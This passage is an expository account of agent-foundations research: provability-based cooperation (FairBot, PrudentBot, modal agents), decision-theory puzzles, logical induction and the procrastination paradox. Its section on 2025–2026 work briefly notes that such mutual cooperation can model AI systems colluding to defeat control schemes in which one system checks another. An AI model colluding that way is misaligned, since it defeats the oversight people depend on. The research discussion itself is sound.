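It is harder to see that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so both seem bound to find no proof and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including Critch, got the answer wrong at first.

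In fact they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the programs' code. If there is a proof that one cooperates, the other finds it and cooperates.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

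No similar argument leads to defection. FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA cannot prove that a statement has no proof in PA unless it can also prove its own consistency.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Slepnev with this result and show that it holds even if the two programs use different programming languages and different code numbers for sentences. The programs can even reason in theories that contradict each other, one adding to PA the axiom that PA is consistent and the other the axiom that it is not, because the PA proof above is also a proof in both theories.

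When both players use FairBot, neither gains by switching to another program, because an opponent of FairBot gets 2 if it provably cooperates and at most 1 otherwise. This makes the pair a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperation can be stable but not that players will reach it.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues argued against regarding this as decent behaviour, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This can be modelled as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.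 Anything whose behaviour doesn't depend on what an agent will do can play the part of CooperateBot.

Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician and one of the paper's six authors, had already designed an agent called Masquerade that came close to what the group wanted. It exploited CooperateBot but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. At the workshop, according to LaVictoire, announcing *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* in 2013, nobody found anything better until Bárász and Herreshoff had written a program that worked out how such agents play each other. With its help the group found PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent X if both of these conditions hold:

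- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The first condition protects PrudentBot from exploitation. The second tests whether X would cooperate with anyone at all. Its play against four opponents is as follows:

- **DefectBot.** PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot defects.
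- **CooperateBot.** It cooperates even with DefectBot, so the second condition fails. PrudentBot defects and earns 3.
- **FairBot.** FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves the opposite, so a consistent PA has no such proof. PA+1 can follow this reasoning, and the second condition holds. What remains is that PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. By the same argument as for two FairBots, both cooperate.
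- **Another PrudentBot.** PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, again because PA is consistent, and the rest of the argument is the same.

The stronger theory is essential, since PA cannot prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. That defection depends on PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove. If both conditions used PA, two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

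| Program | Earns against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against a rewritten copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements about what the opponent does against it and against simpler modal agents are provable. The rules of such agents can be written in GL, the logic of provability, which guarantees that a game between any two of them has exactly one outcome. A computer can find that outcome without searching through proofs.

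The calculation proceeds in levels. At level 0, □φ is true for every φ. At each later level, □φ is true if φ was true at all the lower levels. PA proves a statement about the agents' actions if it is true at every level, and PA+1 proves it if it is true at every level from 1 up. Each agent's real action is the one it eventually settles on.

| Agent and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
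|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against another FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

Level 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot rule this case out, but PA+1 can.

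CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it treats two programs differently even when they behave identically. Barasz and colleagues also proved that PrudentBot's reference to a third party is unavoidable. Suppose that a modal agent's action depends only on how its opponent plays against it, and that PA proves the agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds this proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. The agent then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both.

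### Why there is no best program

No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because an opponent might cooperate with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues hoped PrudentBot might be the best modal agent in some weaker sense, but ran into several difficulties.

Modal agents can reward foolish behaviour. TrollBot cooperates with X only when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot but not with PrudentBot. If two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

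Modal agents also cannot distinguish between programs that behave identically but have different code. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot, whether or not that program cooperates with JustBot. A program that recognises FairBot's exact code could therefore cooperate with FairBot alone and exploit JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because FairBot and JustBot differ only in their code.

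Finally, a modal agent looks at only finitely many levels. WaitFairBot defects at every level up to some number K and then behaves much like FairBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough.

Readers of LaVictoire's announcement worried that in practice such agents would defect against anyone much smarter than themselves. Someone replied that a sophisticated program can make its response to a particular opponent easy to prove, even if the rest of the program is complicated. Cooperating with programs too complicated to analyse would be worse, because it would reward programmers for hiding an intention to defect.

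The agents that Barasz and colleagues studied exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations, so the researchers did not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas. They also left open what happens in games with several good outcomes, where analogues of FairBot must still agree on one, and in three-player games where the players must divide a prize by majority vote.

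### The September workshop

The September workshop was about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The participants included Dai, Drescher, Slepnev, LaVictoire, Christiano and Yudkowsky, as well as Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, and Ilya Shpitser of the University of Southampton.

Much of the discussion started from Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor, Omega, offers a player a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. Omega has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it causes. Since the choice can't change what is already in the boxes, the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends taking only the closed box.

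Both theories have trouble with counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid after heads. A player who has seen heads gains nothing by paying, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that follows either theory therefore refuses to pay after heads, though it would have endorsed paying if asked beforehand, as *Updateless Decision Theory* notes. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself before the toss.

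Dai proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treated the agent as an algorithm and the world as a program that calls it, perhaps in several places. Omega's prediction and the agent's choice are two calls to the same algorithm. After seeing heads, the agent still considers the tails case. It picks the response to "heads" that gives the best average result over all the worlds it cared about at the start, so it pays. Dai's proposal relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what follows from each possible output.

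Slepnev brought to the workshop a version in which a digit of pi replaces the coin, and described the result in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013). An agent too weak to calculate the digit should agree to pay. A stronger agent that finds the digit obvious sees no gamble and refuses. But if the weak agent built the strong one, it would design its successor to pay. Yet the strong agent should calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet.

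Slepnev and Christiano first tried building theories one axiom at a time, checking only for short contradictions. This could get stuck when both a statement and its negation led to a short contradiction. They then scored theories by how many consistency checks they passed, but by this measure PA "counterfactually implied" both its own consistency and its own inconsistency.

Their third attempt seemed to work. It draws valid proofs at random from several theories, some of which may be inconsistent, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". For each program the agent could run, it takes the sampled proofs that running the program leads to some utility, and treats the share of those proofs that give a particular utility as the probability of that utility. The agent uses these probabilities to choose a program rather than an action, so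 it can pick one that calculates the digit before betting. Slepnev called this UDT1.5, to avoid using up a full version number on something that might be wrong. It gives the right answers only with a suitable weighting of the theories, which the workshop did not supply.

Yudkowsky contributed *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013). The closed box now shows a number, 1033, and pays $1 million if the number is prime. Omega picks a prime if it predicts the player will take only the closed box, and a composite number if it predicts the player will take both. A separate lottery has drawn the same number and pays $2 million if the number is composite. The player has no time to work out whether 1033 is prime.

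Causal decision theory takes both boxes because the choice cannot change the number. Evidential decision theory also takes both, because doing so is evidence that the number is composite and that the lottery will pay. *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem* (2021) describes this as a rare case in which the two theories agree with each other but not with functional decision theory, a later relative of Dai's approach.

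A commenter argued that taking one box is the better policy by comparing a player who always takes one box with a player who takes both only when the numbers match. The lottery draws a composite number equally often for both players. When the lottery number is composite, the first player collects $3 million in total. The second also collects $3 million if Omega shows a different number, which must then be prime, but only $2,001,000 if Omega shows the same number. When the lottery number is prime, both players collect $1 million. Taking both boxes therefore changes how often the numbers match, but does not make the lottery pay more often.

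MIRI said the workshop had made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory and had produced a list of well-posed problems. Its archive page still describes the results as being written up.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Slepnev had also written a precise, proof-based version of updateless decision theory in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent and the world are both fixed programs, and the world calls the agent. For each action, the agent looks for a proof of the form "if I take this action, my utility is u", then takes the action with the highest proven value.

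An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, and this can lead the agent to choose the worse option. Suppose that the agent can take $5 or $10, and let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 1". If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the 5 and gets 5. The claim about the 10 is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10. So if S is provable, S is true. When the agent's search is arranged so that it acts on a proof of S before any other, this reasoning can be carried out in PA, which therefore proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, and the agent takes the 5.

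The same mechanism makes two FairBots cooperate, but here it leads to a bad decision. The theory is sound and S is true, but S does not show what the 10 is worth. Slepnev constructed a concrete agent that makes this mistake. Drescher's example with probabilities has the same structure.

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, one of seven short reports from the December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein asked whether Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents have this weakness. In their basic form they do not. A tiling agent needs only a proof that if it takes the action it chooses, it achieves its goal. Since the agent does take that action, this statement cannot be true merely because its first half is false. If the goal is a utility of at least 7, for example, the agent can take the 10 but never the 5.

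The problem comes back if the agent compares actions. Suppose its default is to take the 10, and it switches only if it can prove that another action is better. It may prove that taking the 10 would give 1 and taking the 5 would give 5, and so switch to the 5. The claim about the 10 seems false, but it is again true because the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's asteroid example follows a rule of this kind, so their way of handling self-modification did not settle how a proof-based agent should weigh its options.

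In one of Slepnev's remedies, known as "playing chicken", the agent immediately takes any action that it proves it will not take. A sound theory can then never prove that the agent will reject an action, which removes the usual source of the misleading proofs. Soares and Fallenstein later treated the difficulty as part of a broader question about what would follow if a fixed program gave an output it does not actually give. They examined one approach based on graphs and another based on proof search.

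### Shorter proofs and limited searches

The FairBot of the 2014 paper searches an infinite set of proofs, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues said that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length would extend their results to real programs. Critch supplied a theorem for this purpose in 2016, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length, measured in characters, that grows fast enough with k. Critch's theorem is:

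**If a theory proves that, for every k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.**

For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with search limit k cooperate. They defect if the limit is too small for any useful proof, and cooperate if it is large enough. Löb's argument needs only a few steps to prove that they cooperate. It doesn't have to describe each program proving things about the other, over and over, which would exceed any limit. The proof still has to mention k, but k is short in binary, taking only 333 digits for a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

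Critch's result also covers agents that are not FairBots. Any two agents cooperate once their limits are large enough, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate, and that each limit makes extra allowance for the length of the opponent's code.

A later argument, known as Payor's lemma, gives cooperation without the diagonal lemma. Let E be "both agents cooperate", and let each agent cooperate if it can prove □E → E, meaning "if it is provable that we both cooperate, then we do". From the agents' code, PA proves □(□E → E) → E. It can then prove these lines:

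1. E → (□E → E), which is a tautology.
2. □E → □(□E → E), from line 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □E → E, from line 2 and the agents' code.
4. □(□E → E), from line 3 by P1.
5. E, from line 4 and the agents' code.

The agents differ slightly from FairBot, because each looks for a conditional promise instead of a proof that the other will cooperate outright.

Simulation can also work if something stops the regress. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, some simulation in the chain eventually cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that choice. If ε is 5%, this takes about 20 levels on average, but the program also cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of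 Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that this program and proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other.

### Programs and language models, 2025 and 2026

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of programs with limited proof searches in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. It also settles an open question about two programs, DupocBot and CupodBot. DupocBot, which is FairBot with a search limit, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

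Their proof uses a transposition argument, which can work as follows. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so a proof that CupodBot cooperates becomes an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. If both proofs were within the search limit, DupocBot would find the first and cooperate, contradicting the second. So neither proof is within the limit. Both searches fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot, which cooperates by default, gets the worst payoff in the game.

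*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats FairBot as a proof of concept and describes an automated system that writes Lean proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. Other researchers have used language models, which can write programs for such games and read their opponents' code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests them in settings that include the Prisoner's Dilemma. Using language models is closer to practice than searching for proofs in PA, but a model's reading of a program lacks the guarantee of a proof.

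Duclaux and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that each program sees the other's entire code. In their model, a program receives only the probability of each program it might be facing. This can represent an agent that has put some questions to another, or knows only that both come from the same family of models. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation under replicator dynamics, in which programs that score higher become more common.

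This bears on an objection a commenter raised under LaVictoire's 2013 announcement. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot earns as much as everyone else, so CooperateBots can spread by chance, and DefectBots can then exploit them and take over. PrudentBots do not prevent this, because a population of them can first drift into FairBots. Replicator dynamics can favour cooperation among the programs already present, but they do not add new ones by mutation, so the experiments do not fully answer the objection.

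The 2014 paper presented mutual cooperation as the good outcome, but Duclaux and colleagues use it to model collusion. Some methods of controlling AI systems have one system check or argue against another, and these methods fail if the two systems cooperate against the people relying on them. A designer using such methods may want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

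## Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics: July to December 2013

FairBot and the tiling agents act only on proofs, so they ignore any statement they have not proved, however plausible it is. An agent with limited time needs to take unproved statements into account. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the player sees the number 1033 and has no time to test whether it is prime, but can still make a good guess. About 14% of numbers of that size are prime. The number is odd and does not end in 5, which raises the probability to about 36%, and it is not divisible by 3, which raises it to about 54%. The player's estimate changes through further reasoning, without any new observations.

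Coherent probabilities cannot represent logical uncertainty, such as doubt about an unproved theorem, because they give every theorem probability 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

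The usual argument for the rules of probability has the same impossible requirement. The argument is that anyone who breaks the rules will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can sell such bets to anyone who has not, so only a reasoner who knows every consequence of its beliefs is safe. For example, the seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. It equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, so this belief and his other beliefs about multiplication together implied that 0 = 1.

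### Theories drawn at random

The July workshop started from a prior, a set of probabilities to hold before seeing any evidence. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, had proposed it in 2012. It comes from a process that builds a theory at random:

1. Generate a sentence by choosing its symbols at random. Long sentences require more choices, so each of them is less likely.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those already kept, and otherwise discard it.
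3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever appears in the list. A theorem never contradicts the sentences already in the list, so the process eventually adds it and its probability is 1. A sentence that logic refutes never enters the list, so its probability is 0. For any other sentence, the process eventually adds either the sentence or its negation, so their probabilities add to 1. Demski proved that the prior obeys the remaining rules of probability.

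The preference for short sentences lets the prior learn from examples. Suppose, to simplify, that the process has a 1% chance of drawing "every number has property Q" early on, and otherwise settles Q(0), Q(1), Q(2) and so on by tossing fair coins. Ten tosses all land heads about once in a thousand attempts, so ten positive examples raise the probability of the general law from 1% to about 91%.

In the full prior, though, the probability of the law never approaches 1. The process may draw "0 has Q" and "if a number has Q, so does the next", which together imply Q(n) for every ordinary number n. It may then draw "some number lacks Q". Without an induction axiom for Q, these sentences don't contradict each other, because the exception can be a nonstandard number, so no number of examples rules this theory out. Demski acknowledged that this fits the semantics of first-order logic but seemed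 undesirable in other cases.

No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no program can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. To estimate the probability of A, it builds many random lists, stops each when A or its negation turns up, and allows more search time for each new list. The share of lists that end with A converges to A's probability. The approximation also handles logical uncertainty to some extent. If a theorem's proof is too long to find in the time available, the program treats the theorem like any other unproved sentence and assigns it a probability based on how well it fits the evidence.

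### The price of certainty about general laws

A Π1 statement has the form "for all x, F(x)", where a program can check F(x) for any given x. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. One counterexample refutes such a statement. A Π2 statement has the form "for all x there is a y such that F(x, y)". The twin prime conjecture, for example, states that for every x there is a larger y such that y and y + 2 are both prime. Checking cases cannot refute a Π2 statement, because if no y has been found for some x, the search may not have gone far enough.

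Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more cases of a true Π1 statement should approach certainty that it is true. At the July workshop Will Sawin of Princeton and Demski proved that this has a high price. In outline:

**If a program's probabilities converge to a coherent limit that gives every true Π1 statement probability 1, that limit gives some true Π2 statement probability 0.**

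A short argument uses the diagonal lemma. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that the program gives φ after n rounds of calculation. The lemma supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "for every m there is an n greater than m such that Pₙ(G) is below 1/m". This is a Π2 statement, because any value of Pₙ(G) can be checked by running the program.

Suppose G is false. Then for some m, Pₙ(G) is at least 1/m for every n greater than m. That is a true Π1 statement, so the limit gives it probability 1. It also contradicts G, so the limit gives G probability 0. But Pₙ(G) never falls below 1/m after round m, so its limit cannot be 0. G must therefore be true. So for every m, some later value is below 1/m, and since the values converge, they converge to 0.

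The result does not imply that familiar Π2 statements such as the twin prime conjecture get low probabilities, since G is built to defeat a particular program. But G need not be much longer than that program. MIRI's *New report* (2014), which released the proof 17 months after the workshop, emphasises that short true statements can get arbitrarily low probabilities. A Bayesian reasoner who gives a statement probability 0 can never raise it, whatever the evidence.

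No method can therefore be coherent and computable in the limit while also assigning probability 1 to every true Π1 statement and a nonzero probability to every statement it cannot refute. Demski's prior does not assign probability 1 to every true Π1 statement. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had proposed an alternative in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) that does confirm general laws and avoids extreme probabilities, but according to Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski's theorem implies that no program can approximate it.

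### The 90% problem

In December the participants asked what else a good prior should do. Jeremy Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, lists four requirements for a mathematician who can keep only finitely many sentences in mind:

- A program can calculate the probabilities, and can quickly approximate the effect of a new axiom.
- As the mathematician considers more sentences, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which the sentences arrive.
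- A sentence of length ℓ has a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, unless logic rules it out.
- If the mathematician learns that 90% of a series of statements are true, each one has a probability of about 0.9, unless logic requires otherwise.

The fourth took up most of the discussion, because Christiano had noticed that Demski's prior seems to violate it. Suppose that nothing is known about a property Q, and the mathematician learns that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ have it. According to Hahn, the process then tosses a fair coin for each Q(n) it draws. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ tosses it has used up all 10⁹⁹ permitted exceptions, and it must make the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ statements true. The average probability is still 90%, but the process tends to draw short statements first. So Q(1) gets a probability of about 0.5, as does Q(n) for any huge number n with a short description, such as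 the last 100 digits of the whole part of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π. The prior makes easily described numbers more likely to be exceptions, although nothing connects their descriptions with Q.

Earlier work had focused on the opposite step, from individual cases to a general rule. Demski's prior could learn a rule such as "90% of these numbers have Q", but went wrong when applying it to a single number.

One reader objected that the note did not condition correctly. If a, b and c are unrelated statements, fair coins make all eight combinations of their truth values equally likely. Learning q, the statement that exactly one of them is true, leaves three combinations, still equally likely, so each statement should have a probability of 1/3. The process Hahn described instead accepts q at the start and then tosses coins. It makes a true half the time and otherwise tosses a coin between b and c, which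 get 1/4 each. The reader argued that this is not Bayesian conditioning, and that correct conditioning would give 90% in the original example.

Hahn admitted to having written the note in a hurry, but answered that q is itself a sentence the process can draw. Suppose it settles a first, then q, then b and c. Among the theories that contain q, a is true in half, b in a quarter and c in a quarter, even with correct conditioning. The answer depends on when the process settles q:

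| The process settles q | Probability of a, given q | Of b | Of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| before b and c | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| after a and b, or last | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

This reply is strong when the numbers are large. The chance that 10¹⁰⁰ fair coins give exactly 90% heads is less than one in 10^(10⁹⁹). The statement "exactly 90% of these numbers have Q" is short, so the process is far more likely to draw it early than to make it true by luck. Nearly all the theories that remain after conditioning therefore contain that statement, or something that implies it, from an early stage.

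Demski was also unconvinced, because many short theories imply the 90% figure in other ways, such as "Q holds for every number not divisible by 10", and these would become much more probable. The coin-tossing theories might therefore be an unrepresentative minority. Someone replied with a sequence in which each statement has a 90% chance of being true and no simple rule fits the cases seen so far. The prior might come to predict that about 90% of the next 10¹⁰⁰ statements are true and still put the easily described ones nearer to 50%. It could also give weight to theories that combine random sources. If Q(n) holds whenever at least one of two fair coins lands heads, its probability is 75%, and a third coin raises this to 87.5%. The discussion did not establish that such theories would dominate for the easily described statements.

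Some simple repairs fail. Drawing all sentences with equal probability removes the bias against easily described numbers, but it also removes the preference for simple theories, which the prior needs in order to learn. Choosing uniformly among all consistent combinations of truth values gives the right answer for a, b and c, but the result depends heavily on which sentences are in the set and does not converge as the set grows. Christiano and the others had considered switching from one method to the other partway through.

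Hahn reports three more promising ideas, none of them finished. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent probabilities that maximise a quantity resembling entropy, which measures how spread out they are. The second idea was to change what the mathematician learns, from "90% of the statements are true" to "a statement drawn at random, with short ones favoured, is true with probability 90%". This was the most promising, but the language would need new symbols to describe how the process draws sentences. The third was to draw groups of sentences together, using the fact that a sequence with 90% true statements can be compressed.

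### A market in theorems

Later work at MIRI first tried to repair the prior. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a version by Fallenstein, Demski and a colleague that draws programs instead of single sentences, where each program may print infinitely many sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* then sketched an argument, with an admitted gap, that this version lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction when used to predict observations.

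The researchers also began to ask how well a method could guess the answers to a sequence of ever harder questions before each answer was known. This is more informative than testing the method on one theorem, where it can reach the right answer simply by waiting for the proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues built their theory on this idea, treating probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. Each day a slow proof search adds to the list of known theorems. By day n, for example, it may have found everything PA can prove in n characters. Traders are programs that see all the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. Their running time can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

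A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited, counting every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader that buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA doesn't prove. If PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and they cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

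**A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.**

The paper constructs one in two steps. The first deals with a single trader. Each sentence's price is adjusted by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at that price (or subtracting the number it would sell) and keeping the result between 0 and 1. Traders must respond continuously to prices, so Brouwer's theorem, a simpler relative of Kakutani's, guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. A program can search for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all time.

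The second step combines all the traders into one. Trader k joins on day k, with a separate version for every whole-dollar budget b, and each version's trades have weight 2^−(k+b). With these weights, all the versions together can lose at most $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its versions would make unlimited gains, and so would the combination. The first step sets prices that the combination cannot exploit, so no individual trader can exploit the market either.

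Continuity also avoids the liar paradox by giving up perfect precision, as probabilistic reflection does. Suppose a sentence amounts to "my price is below 50 cents". If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above, no price would work. A continuous trader must have a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

### What logical inductors achieve

The proofs describe a trader that would profit if the theorems were false. Suppose that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can prove this only one input at a time, by running the program. If the price of "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy shares each time and profit once the proofs arrived. So the price approaches $1, although the proof may arrive long after day n. Similarly, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approach a total of $1, even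 while each statement is uncertain.

A similar theorem comes close to solving the 90% problem. Suppose 90% of the statements in a sequence are true, and no method available to the traders can pick out an infinite part of the sequence with a different proportion. Then the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 90 cents. If the easily described cases stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy those shares and gain an average of 40 cents on each. But the theorem is about the long run in infinite sequences, so it does not guarantee the right answer to the workshop's original question, which was about one count of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰.

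| Requirement from December 2013 | Demski's prior | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| Computable, with quick updates | Computable for finite sets of sentences, but apparently not quickly | Computable, but far from quick |
| Coherent limit | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of at least 2^−ℓ | Yes | Up to a constant factor, with the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence in place of ℓ |
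| About 0.9 for each case | Apparently not | In the long run, for sequences without a usable pattern |

The July theorem still applies to a logical inductor, which never gives an unprovable sentence a limiting probability of 1 and so never becomes certain of true Π1 statements that PA cannot prove, such as PA's own consistency. It does become confident, for any computable function f, that PA has no contradiction with a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer, which later made logical inductors a candidate basis for an agent's trust in itself. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 goals from the literature, and their method meets 12 of them, at least in the limit. The three it misses are certainty about true Π1 statements, efficiency, and a way of deciding which questions deserve thought. It is unclear how well the method meets the other two, reasoning sensibly from false mathematical assumptions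 and giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues called it "ultimately impractical". Every day it tries lists of prices until one works, testing each list against every way of making the traded sentences true or false. With 300 unrelated sentences, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways. The guarantees also barely constrain the prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still count as a logical inductor.

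### Repairing the Bayesian approach

Participants in the 2013 workshops had hoped to start from a fixed prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Logical inductors do not work this way, and in early 2018 *All Mathematicians are Trollable* identified a serious problem with the approach. Suppose A and B are independent and each has a probability of 1/2. Learning that A implies B rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, so the probability of A falls to 1/3 and that of B rises to 2/3. Someone who states only carefully chosen theorems can therefore push a Bayesian's belief in an undecided sentence as far up or down as they like, as often as they like.

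Sam Eisenstat found a way round this, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. His method keeps Demski's random list but treats its order as the order in which proofs appear. When a proof of A arrives, the reasoner updates on "A was the next sentence on the list", not merely on A. An undecided sentence could always be the next one, so its probability never falls below the chance of drawing it in a single attempt. The probabilities converge, and their limit depends only on which sentences eventually get proofs, not the order of the proofs. This satisfies the second requirement of December 2013. These results do not address the 90% problem.

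Work on learning partial patterns has continued, for example with Kusum's 2026 predictor, which uses reflective oracles. A logical inductor can instead run as an ordinary program, though one much too slow to use.

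## The limits of trusting a successor: December 2013 and after

Both 2013 constructions let a chain of agents continue forever, but each has an odd feature. Herreshoff's theories all prove the falsehood that ZF is inconsistent, and Fallenstein's agents behave as if only the next κ steps mattered. At the December 2013 workshop, participants found that agents that fully trust their successors cannot avoid such oddities.

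### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. Each day it can press the button itself or hand over to a successor with the same goal. It hands over only if it can prove that some later agent will press the button. Yudkowsky wrote up the case as "The Procrastination Paradox", one of the seven reports MIRI released after the workshop.

Number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let agent n reason in the theory Tₙ. Suppose that each theory trusts the next without restriction, which means that Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Agent n can then prove the following:

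1. Agent n+1 either presses the button or does not.
2. If it does, some agent after n presses the button.
3. If it does not, then by its own rule it has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that some agent after n+1 will.
4. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so some agent after n+1 will press the button.
5. In both cases, some agent after n presses the button.

Agent n therefore leaves the button alone. Every other agent finds the same proof and does the same, so no agent ever presses the button, and every theory in the sequence has proved a false statement.

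The argument works without a real button, because the agents can be defined as imaginary programs in arithmetic. Take any sequence of theories that a computer can list, where each theory contains PA and fully trusts its successor. Each theory will prove the false statement about these agents, so the theories cannot all be sound. Herreshoff's theories fully trust their successors, so they must prove something false, even though they are consistent.

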